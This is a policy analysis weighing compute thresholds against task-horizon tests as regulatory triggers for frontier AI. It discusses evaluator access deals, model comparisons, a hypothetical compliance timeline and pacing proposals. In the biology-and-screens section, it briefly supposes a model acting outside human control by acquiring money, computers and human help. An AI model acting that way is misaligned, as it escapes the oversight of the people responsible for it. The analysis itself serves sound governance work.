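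Private tasks help the auditor find inflated scores. A model that does much better on public tasks than on private ones of the same length may have trained on the public ones, but the gap could also be due to chance, as METR suspected when Opus 4.6 showed one. Private tasks may not stay private, because a closed model usually runs on servers that the developer controls or rents, and the developer could record the tasks during the test. A law could forbid developers to keep the tasks or train on them, and the agency could reserve some tasks for audits so that no developer had seen them before.

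### The access agreements of autumn 2026

AI companies have recently, and voluntarily, given outside assessors much better access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. The six-member team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require some redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

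Access like this could make both triggers easier to audit. Someone working inside the company can see which scaffold its engineers use, ask about a gap in the logs and notice an unannounced model. The public may not learn everything that person finds. Anthropic, for example, redacted material from METR's November assessment.

OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on scope, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with limited access and the right to explain those limits publicly.

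Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI must approve the staff and any request for more access. OpenAI covers the computing costs but doesn't pay Transluce. It may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about unreleased models. Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

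Transluce itself warns that this isn't comparable to employee-level access, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's commitment.

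Some earlier arrangements gave companies more control over the text. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the Opus 5.5 evaluation, though METR signed off on the final version. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol and its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to a confidential draft, and METR did so without changing its conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could withdraw at any time and redact any non-public information about themselves. METR explicitly noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions.

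These arrangements work reasonably well with a company that wants an honest assessment. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) used evidence that included internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR acknowledged that its practices would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review. A company trying to stay below a legal threshold might do so, for example by refusing access to the model that mattered or withdrawing when the results looked bad.

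A law would therefore have to let the agency, rather than the developer, appoint the assessor and decide what it could see, and would have to treat withdrawal as a refusal to be tested. The public version of the assessor's report could still be redacted. Under Transluce's agreement, the full report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and a law could require that the regulator get it too. The full report would have to cover unreleased models, because an "incognito" teacher would be one.

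## Which better tracks dangerous capability?

Neither measure tracks danger well. Of ten well-known models released between 2024 and 2026, seven prompted extra safeguards or a restricted release. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably have caught all seven, along with two of the other three. An eight-hour task horizon would have caught none of those three, but it would have missed four of the seven. The main worry with those four was biological or chemical weapons, which METR's software tasks don't cover.

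### From compute to capability

A model's average score over many benchmarks follows its training compute fairly closely, but its score on any one skill is harder to predict. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen used the results of smaller models to predict those of models with ten times the compute. His predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average over a set of hard tasks, and about 18 points for individual tasks. The larger error matters more to lawmakers because they usually worry about a few particular skills.

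Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared training compute with task horizon directly. Their model is:

ln Y = a + γ(ln A + ln C)

Y is the 50% horizon, C is training compute, and A measures how efficient the developer's algorithms are. The exponent γ determines how quickly the horizon rises with compute. Doubling the horizon would take twice the compute if γ were 1, and four times the compute if γ were 0.5.

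To hold A steady, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes trained in nearly the same way. They measured the Llama horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores. The resulting 30 data points cover about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single value of γ explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after correcting for how well each training run divided its compute between parameters and text. The researchers don't consider this result decisive, because it rests on two families and the horizons level off somewhat for the largest models.

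The 91% is also less useful to a regulator than it sounds. The fit gave each model family its own starting point, so the 91% covers only differences between models that one developer made in the same way. A regulator has to compare models from different companies and years, and A can differ greatly between them.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much A matters. Horizons grew 3.3-fold a year up to early 2025, OpenAI's research compute grew about as fast, and Whitfill and colleagues put algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. If training compute grew at the same rate as research compute, then:

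γ ≈ ln 3.3 / (ln 3.3 + ln 3.5) ≈ 0.49

With that exponent, ten times the compute makes the horizon about 3.1 times longer, and two years of better algorithms make it about 3.4 times longer. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP would therefore have a slightly longer horizon than one trained two years earlier with 10^26.

Horizons seem to have tracked compute less closely since then. If training compute quadruples every year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, the formula predicts that horizons will grow 3.6-fold a year, but the latest reported rate is about tenfold. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, and a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The best models had reportedly reached about 40 hours by November. Reasoning models probably explain much of this faster growth. Epoch AI found that they improve roughly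 two to three times as fast as other models.

### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against using compute to judge risk in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will probably miss the models that matter. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which doesn't reliably indicate when a particular ability will appear. Small models also kept overtaking much larger ones. In one of Hooker's examples, Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, an older model with more than 20 times as many parameters.

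The gap is smaller in compute, because Meta trained the small model on far more text:

Falcon 180B: 6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

So the better model used about a fifth of the compute, seven months later.

Heim and Koessler answer that a first filter doesn't need to rank models correctly, as long as it excludes the many weak ones and keeps those at the frontier. Hooker's example doesn't refute this, since both models were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP and neither was at the frontier.

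GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are a harder case for compute thresholds, because both were at the frontier and GPT-5, the better model, very probably used less training compute. A threshold well below both models still works as a filter, but one placed between them covers only the weaker model.

### Ten models

To count misses, the table treats a model as dangerous if its developer added stronger safeguards against severe misuse, or if someone restricted its release. This standard is generous because it can include models that were never shown to be dangerous. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added protections to several 2025 models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help with weapons, though they couldn't prove it either.

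| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | 50% horizon | Tests and safeguards | 10^25? | 10^26? | 8 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 4 × 10^25 | under 1 h (estimate) | Meta found no significant help for hackers or weapon makers | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 6 × 10^25 (estimate) | under 1 h (estimate) | Below OpenAI's "High" risk level | Yes | No | No |
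| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | undisclosed | 1.3 to 2 h (estimate) | ASL-3 safeguards, for weapons risks | Probably | Unknown | No |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10^26 (estimate) | 1 h 50 min | xAI added filters for biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 10^25 to 10^26 (estimate) | 2 h 17 min | "High" biological and chemical safeguards, as a precaution | Probably | Probably not | No |
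| gpt-oss-120b, open-weight (August 2025) | 3 × 10^24 (estimate) | under 2 h 17 min | Below "High" even after OpenAI fine-tuned it for harm | No | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | undisclosed | 4 h 49 min | ASL-3 safeguards | Probably | Unknown | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | undisclosed | about 12 h | ASL-3 safeguards | Probably | Unknown | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | undisclosed | probably above 16 h (estimate) | Finds and exploits serious software flaws; Anthropic limited access | Probably | Unknown | Probably |
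| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | undisclosed | 11.3 h | The government told OpenAI to stagger its release | Probably | Unknown | Yes |

The compute figures are the weakest part of this comparison. The Grok 4 estimate is Epoch AI's, and the one for gpt-oss-120b assumes 40% utilisation over the 2.1 million H100-hours that OpenAI reported. Anthropic doesn't publish its totals, but its leading models almost certainly used more than 10^25 FLOP, since a run of that size costs only about $14 million. Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence which of the newer models passed 10^26 FLOP.

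Some of the horizons are also inferred. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread, gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4, but only an 80% horizon of 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4. A 50% horizon is usually four to six times longer, so the table gives a range for that model. METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its list on the same day in May as the warning about measurements above 16 hours, which suggests that the model's estimate was above 16 hours.

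Small differences between rows mean little. For OpenAI's o3, tdo gives 92 minutes, while the current version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues gives about 110. A systematic error in human times as large as the one ErnestScribbler considered could move the estimates for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol below eight hours, or the estimate for Opus 4.5 above eight hours.

Taking the "probably" entries at face value, the count is:

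| Threshold | Missed, out of 7 | Needlessly caught, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 0 | 2 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1 to 6 | 0 |
| 8-hour horizon | 4 | 0 |
| 1-hour horizon | 0 | 0 or 1 |

The last row suggests that eight hours was too high a threshold for these dangers, and that a lower one would have done at least as well as 10^25 FLOP. The lower threshold would still have been high enough to measure properly, because the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes ends at about 30 minutes.

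The result changes under a stricter standard that counts only Mythos Preview as dangerous, because its ability was demonstrated and not merely impossible to rule out. Both triggers then cover Mythos Preview, but the 10^25 compute threshold also covers eight other models unnecessarily, while the eight-hour horizon covers two. Whether the horizon tracks dangerous capability better than compute therefore depends on whether models given precautionary safeguards in 2025 count as dangerous.

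A more serious problem with the sample is that capability, horizons and companies' caution all rose over the same two years, so almost any quantity that rose with them would look like a good predictor. Even a rule that covered every model released after April 2025 would have caught all seven dangerous models and only one harmless one, gpt-oss-120b, without measuring anything. It is better to compare models released at about the same time. Grok 4 came out a month before GPT-5 and probably used at least five times the compute, yet its horizon was slightly shorter and it prompted similar precautions. The horizon was the better guide in that pair, but one pair isn't much evidence, and a proper study would need the compute totals that companies keep secret.

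### Hacking and automated research

A task horizon should track danger most closely in hacking. METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, and finding a flaw in a program draws on the same skills as fixing one. As Newsroom America explains, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. A computer can also check whether an exploit works, so developers can train models to write exploits in the same way.

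A time horizon measured on general software tasks can overstate or understate how dangerous a particular model is. Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly on METR's cybersecurity tasks, so its horizon of almost five hours probably overstated how much it could help a hacker. More worryingly, a developer could train a model heavily on exploits and little else, and its average over all software tasks would understate its hacking ability. AISI's separate horizon for hacking tasks avoids both errors. Training compute would be no help in distinguishing a model trained on exploits from a harmless one trained with the same amount.

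Both triggers measure what a model could do, without accounting for safeguards that limit what customers can get from it. Mythos and Fable, for example, share the same training, so a compute count would treat them alike. A horizon test would too, if it were run on versions without refusals.

Automated AI research is also mostly software work, but the companies' own evidence on it is mixed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic (RSI is recursive self-improvement). METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the speedup. It added that much of the evidence it couldn't publish had several plausible interpretations. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no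 significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI is automating some parts of the work.

The two findings needn't conflict. Anthropic may have better models for research or use them more widely, and METR measured the pace of capability gains, not end-to-end automation. But a task horizon describes only the model. If two companies with similar models can differ this much, the horizon can show that acceleration is possible at a company, but not whether it is happening.

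How much a long horizon matters for this danger also depends on what limits AI research. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, growth in compute for experiments limits how fast algorithms improve, and the number and skill of researchers make no difference. If that is right, a company that replaced its researchers with AI would gain little speed, and the best warning sign would be its compute for experiments, which a law's count of training compute usually leaves out. They make this assumption partly for simplicity and say it rules out runaway progress driven by software alone. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest otherwise, since AI could hardly have caused most of the speed-up if research labour made no difference. Task horizon is therefore probably the better trigger for automated research, although the evidence comes from one company.

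### Biology, persuasion and work on screens

The four models that the eight-hour threshold missed all had safeguards aimed mainly at biological or chemical weapons. Someone trying to make a pathogen may need short answers, such as why a culture keeps dying or which of two methods is more likely to work. An expert could give many of these in minutes. A model could be very good at giving such answers and still have a short horizon because it is bad at long software projects. Long software horizons may become more relevant if models begin to plan and run experiments by themselves, but that didn't prompt the safeguards in 2025.

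The table offers little support for the idea that compute is a better guide to biological risk, although larger models trained on more text usually know more facts. GPT-4.5 stayed below OpenAI's "High" level, while OpenAI applied the safeguards for that level to GPT-5, which probably used less training compute. Between the two releases, OpenAI changed the post-training, its tests and perhaps its level of caution. The 10^25 threshold covered the biological cases because it covered almost every leading model, including those that Meta and OpenAI had found harmless.

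A model trained on biological data shows the limits of both measures. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, reads and writes DNA sequences. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion tokens of DNA:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Evo 2, a biological model, was trained with more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below every general threshold but more than 20 times the 10^23 threshold that Executive Order 14110 set for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Evo 2 can't attempt software tasks, so it has no task horizon to measure. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, and that choice probably affected its danger more than the amount of training compute did.

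Task horizon is also a poor measure of persuasion, because changing someone's mind has no standard completion time. Google assesses harmful manipulation separately from weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control, with a threat model for each. Either trigger would have to represent all of these risks with a single number.

A model acting outside human control would need more varied skills. It would have to obtain and keep money and computers, and perhaps deal with people. Some of this happens on websites designed for humans, and horizons for screen-based tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, though a model might be able to avoid using the screen by working from the command line.

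The gap won't necessarily last long. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, at different levels. If screen skills also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach today's software level in:

3.6 × log₂ 40 ≈ 19 months, or 3.6 × log₂ 100 ≈ 24 months

At the older pace of a doubling every seven months, the lag would be three to four years. A software horizon can therefore give early warning of abilities in other domains, but only if the lag stays roughly constant. Developers could shorten it by training models specifically to use screens.

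An index that combines many benchmarks can still hide differences between domains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical method for putting benchmarks of different difficulty on a single scale, which Epoch AI publishes as its Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the scores down by subject. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index, 166 to 164, and its 170 in mathematics is a record, but Fable leads in software, 167 to 164. The software score would matter more for a law about hacking, and a regulator who saw only the overall index would think Astra was ahead.

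### Does the horizon carry over to real work?

Most jobs are messier than METR's tasks. METR found that agents' success rate dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Models also did poorly on the judgment tests that Kinniment and colleagues added in November, failing to design a single useful evaluation.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its index.

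The most detailed figures come from *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's study of how its staff use coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. Small budgets are unlikely to be the main reason for the failures, since some researchers' agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day.

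In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used the OpenAI and Google data to argue that benchmark horizons are badly misleading. Naam converted the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of the companies' models into METR horizons and compared those with the horizons the companies found in internal use. At 80% success, the converted horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also estimated that the best models of 1 September would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

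The comparison is less damaging at 50% success, the rate that a legal trigger would probably use. If OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon at work is probably between two and three hours. Setting that against the work week that OpenAI's leading models reportedly manage on benchmarks gives a gap of:

40 / 3 ≈ 13 times, or 40 / 2 = 20 times

This comparison is rough because the two figures may not describe exactly the same models or kinds of task, but a gap of 13 to 20 times is still very large.

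One of the three objections from Naam's critics is that the index is the wrong thing to convert. Lee's figures offer some support for this in OpenAI's case. GPT-6 Astra's overall score is higher than its software score, so converting the overall score would overstate its software horizon. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam couldn't test this properly because Anthropic hasn't released comparable data.

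The remaining objection, that some real tasks are impossible, is the strongest. Suppose 15% of the tasks that staff give to agents can't be done as requested, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent then has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones:

0.80 / 0.85 ≈ 0.94

If 15% of tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to score 80% overall. On the curve fitted to GPT-5 earlier, the 94% horizon is about 29 times shorter than the 50% horizon, whereas the 80% horizon is about 5.5 times shorter. Impossible tasks would therefore shorten the measured 80% horizon about fivefold, but the 50% horizon by only about a third. OpenAI's figures show a somewhat similar pattern. Its internal 50% horizon seems to be 10 to 15 times its 80% horizon, while METR usually finds a ratio of four to six. Impossible tasks could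 thus explain much of Naam's 33-fold gap at 80% success, but a gap of about sixfold would remain even after the fivefold correction. Some of the "impossible" tasks may also be ones where a good employee would have noticed the problem and asked.

If the gap between benchmark and real work stayed the same, lawmakers could allow for it when choosing the threshold. With a gap of 13 to 20 times, eight hours on METR's tasks would correspond to about 24 to 37 minutes of research at OpenAI. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. A threshold based on this year's gap could therefore trigger regulation too early for a later model that had improved mainly on benchmark-like tasks.

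The size of the gap probably also depends on the type of danger. A criminal looking for flaws in published code has a problem much like one of METR's tasks, because all the code is available, nobody needs to consult a colleague, and a working exploit proves success. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Research involves many more of those than hacking does, so lawmakers could reasonably set the horizon threshold for automated research several times higher than the one for hacking.

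## Can the two triggers be combined, or replaced by something better?

A law could use the two triggers in sequence, since training compute is known earlier and a task horizon is the better guide to software ability. Developers whose training compute exceeds a threshold would have to notify the regulator and submit the model for testing, and their other obligations would depend on the test result. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as an initial filter in this way, and a horizon test would be one of the evaluations that follow it.

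### One model, from plan to release

Take an imaginary developer, Larkspur, under an imaginary law. Any company planning a run above 8 × 10^24 FLOP must notify the agency within two weeks of booking the chips. Every finished model above 10^25 FLOP then takes a horizon test, along with a short test of biological and chemical knowledge, which the horizon doesn't measure. The 50% horizon determines the remaining duties:

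- Under one hour, there are none.
- From one to eight hours, the developer must test the model's hacking ability and publish the results, and the agency retests the model every six months.
- At eight hours or more, the developer must also have safeguards and an outside assessor in place before release.

| Date | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Larkspur | Books 10,000 H100s for a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
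| 25 January | Larkspur | Notifies the agency of the model's size, the amount of text and the number of chips |
| February | Agency | Inspects Larkspur's protection against theft and reserves a tester for July |
| 1 March to 27 May | Larkspur | Pre-trains the model at 40% utilisation |
| June | Larkspur | Adds reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| June | Agency | Checks the declared total against the cloud provider's records |
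| 28 June | Larkspur | Hands over the model, a version without refusals and its best scaffold |
| 12 July | Tester | Reports a horizon of 5 hours, with a 95% interval from 2 to 15 |
| 26 July | Tester | Reports a combined estimate of 6 hours after a second test |
| 23 August | Larkspur | Publishes its hacking tests and releases the model |
| February 2028 | Agency | Retests the model with the latest scaffolds |

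The second test in July follows from the earlier sample clause, because the upper end of the first interval was above eight hours. Larkspur chose to pay for the test, and the model stayed in the middle tier. If the model's horizon had been 40 minutes, Larkspur could have released it in mid-July, provided it passed the biology test.

The whole process makes Larkspur wait eight weeks between finishing the model and selling it. The delay matters to a company that has just spent about $50 million on chips, though it could use some of the time to prepare the product.

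### What the second stage can and can't correct

The horizon test can identify models that exceed the compute threshold but are too weak to need much regulation. A company that trains a large model badly, or with old methods, has to file a notice and give a tester access to the model for two weeks, but has few obligations after that. The test becomes more useful as more developers pass a fixed compute threshold, since the agency can use it to exempt weak models from most further requirements without changing the threshold.

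It can also exempt dangerous models. An eight-hour horizon threshold would have exempted four of the seven in the earlier comparison, mostly because the danger was biological. Larkspur therefore has to take the biology test whatever its horizon.

A dangerous model that never passes the first filter is a harder problem. Suppose a rival of Larkspur trains a 30-billion-parameter model on text from a leading chatbot, using 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The model might have a horizon of ten hours, but the rival files no notice and nobody runs the test, so a more accurate test wouldn't help. The same goes for a model that becomes dangerous after release because somebody else fine-tunes it or gives it far more inference compute.

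The best remedy is to set a lower compute threshold as the first filter, which is possible if crossing it brings only a notice and a test rather than every duty at once. At 10^24 FLOP, the rival would have to notify the agency, but so would anyone with about $1.4 million to spend on chips, and the agency might not have enough testers. It could ask smaller developers for their own benchmark scores and test only the models that looked unusually strong. It would also need the power to call in any model, like the European Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP.

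### "Either" and "both"

Larkspur's heavier duties apply only to models that cross both thresholds. Legislators could instead apply them to any model that crosses either one, which would miss fewer dangerous models but cover more harmless ones.

Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, of which 20 are dangerous. The compute threshold catches 16 of the dangerous models and 36 of the 180 harmless ones. The horizon threshold catches 14 of the dangerous models and 9 of the harmless ones. Suppose also that the two make their mistakes independently. The "either" rule then misses only those dangerous models that both thresholds miss:

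20 × (4 / 20) × (6 / 20) = 1.2

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models caught | Horizon tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 4 | 36 | 0 |
| Horizon only | 6 | 9 | 200 |
| Both | about 9 | about 2 | 52 |
| Either | about 1 | about 43 | 148 |

Covering models that meet either trigger, instead of only those that meet both, catches 7.6 more dangerous models but adds 41.4 needless catches. The change is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is at least five and a half times as bad as a needless catch. That is surely true if the duty is to publish a safety report, but less obvious if the duty is to hold back a product until an official approves it.

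It is generous to assume that the two triggers miss models independently, because some models escape both. The DNA model Evo 2 does, and so would a small chatbot that knew a lot about pathogens. If two of the four dangerous models that the compute trigger misses also have short horizons, the "either" rule misses two models instead of about one, and the "both" rule misses eight instead of nine. The more the two triggers miss the same models, the less it matters how a law combines them.

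The "either" rule also needs a horizon test for every model below the compute threshold. At a week and a half each, 148 tests would occupy four or five teams for a year, compared with one or two for the "both" rule. Random sampling would reduce the work, but if the agency tested only 15 of the 148 models, it would have about a two-in-three chance of testing none of the four dangerous ones.

A rule that required a model to meet both thresholds, 10^25 FLOP of training compute and a one-hour task horizon, would have classified all ten real models discussed earlier correctly. This is weak evidence for those particular thresholds, because anyone can find a pair that works after seeing the results.

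### Correcting the compute count

Some proposals keep compute as the only trigger and try to repair it. Ord suggests two thresholds, 10^26 FLOP for ordinary models and perhaps 10^24 for models whose post-training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference. The lower threshold would catch a small model that performs like a far larger one when it thinks for long enough. Ord acknowledges that this adds complexity and makes the threshold less clear. Another problem is that nearly every leading developer now trains its models to reason at length, so Ord's rule would work much like a single threshold of 10^24.

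Effective compute is a more ambitious correction. It multiplies training compute C by a factor M for how much better the developer's methods are than those of some base year:

E = M × C

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses this product, E, to represent a model's overall capability. M consists of the improvements that Anthropic has called "compute multipliers". If a law could use E, better algorithms would no longer make its threshold less effective, and GPT-5 would probably rank above GPT-4.5, which is the correct order.

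M is hard to estimate. Given the range of halving times discussed earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP using methods two years newer than those of the base year could have an effective compute anywhere from 3.6 × 10^25 to 2.6 × 10^27. A developer can narrow this range with its own experiments, but the results are among its most valuable secrets, and M differs from one ability to another. An agency that wanted to know how capable a finished model was would do better to test it than to estimate its effective compute.

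### Composite indices

Training a model for a single benchmark does little to raise its score on a composite index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). An agency could also use the index as a cheap way to choose which models to give a horizon test.

One proposal already uses the index as a trigger. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that companies devote a quarter of their compute to safety once models reach 205. That is nearly 40 points above the best public models, and it is hard to picture what such a model could do. ptd notes that a doubling of METR's horizon used to correspond to about 5 points. If that still held, a model at 205 would be seven or eight doublings away, and a 40-hour horizon would have grown to several years of work.

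The post also shows how unfamiliar the scale is. ptd puts GPT-6 Astra at 169, while Lee's breakdown by subject puts it at 166. That three-point gap would equal a horizon about 1.5 times longer. The two figures may come from different dates or settings, but a statute would have to specify which one counted. As Lee's figures for software and mathematics showed, one overall score can also rank the wrong model highest for a given danger.

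### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose replacing model-based triggers with one based on the developer, such as its yearly spending on AI research or on compute. Much of their argument relies on OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A rule that applied to OpenAI as a company would have covered o1-mini without anyone measuring its training compute.

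They also list questions that will keep coming up if the law relies on a compute count. If a model learns continuously while customers use it, does all that use count as training? If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, should the law cover the next model built on that design, even if it needed little compute? A spending trigger avoids these questions. It also applies before any model exists and suits risks that aren't tied to a single model, such as employees stealing algorithmic secrets or sabotaging safety systems. American law has long regulated banks and insurers at the company level because their risky products change faster than statutes do.

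Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that another technical property would work better than compute, and they expect a less familiar property to be even harder to define. The sample clause for a task horizon is long, which supports their second point.

The best objection to a trigger based on research spending is that it would miss a small company with a dangerous model. Larkspur spent about $50 million on its run, and its rival spent less than $4 million. A threshold of $1 billion in yearly research spending would miss both. Ball and Ramakrishnan are writing about the five to ten American firms at the frontier, where new dangers will probably appear first. Their trigger is a good way to supervise those firms, but it does a poor job of identifying companies that have caught up with them.

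### Limiting research compute

Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would restrict how much compute a company may use to improve its models. They are part of a debate about "pacing", or delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to log every job on their chips, publish the share that goes to capabilities research, and have an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, that share falls from 64% to about 20%, and most of the freed chips serve customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI improving AI, by a year.

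Such limits could stand in for outside assessments of risk, at least for a while. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says the ideal law would set a maximum level of risk and have third parties judge whether each company was below it. But those judgments are subjective and would take time to organise, so the paper proposes starting with simpler rules, such as requiring a company to spend at least 70% of its compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%, to avoid arguments about what counts as safety research.

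*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) makes the strongest argument for limiting research as well as large training runs. If a law delays training runs but researchers keep finding better algorithms, the improvements accumulate unused. A rival could steal the algorithms before the regulator approves a run, and the first approved run could bring a sudden jump in capability. A trigger based on the compute of a single run would not reveal any of these problems.

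The problem with this approach is that capabilities research is hard to define. Making a model better at following instructions, for example, may improve both its safety and its abilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary is fuzzy and would rather count too much work as capabilities research than too little. Companies would also have a strong incentive to relabel capabilities research as something else. In supplements to *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not hold up against that incentive, but that tougher auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

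A delay on using new models for research is the main alternative to a cap on research compute. Under a nine-month delay, a company could use only models at least nine months old to help build the next one. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider the two about equally good but slightly prefer the cap, and would ideally use both. The cap would slow research immediately, while the delay would matter more later, as AI did more of the research.

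Neither policy specifies which companies it should cover. A cap on every firm with a few hundred chips would be absurd, so legislators would still need a threshold. Company spending or total compute would be the natural basis for it.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

A trigger can also depend on how fast a company's models are improving. This could suit a regulator who cares less about any one model than about whether capabilities are growing faster than people can test them.

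Anthropic's safety policy has such a threshold for progress accelerated by AI, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning as much progress in one year as it would otherwise see in two. It compares the pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

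Each of those conditions needs evidence from inside the company. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One weakness was a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence. METR also noted that the report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see.

For its November assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.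 According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

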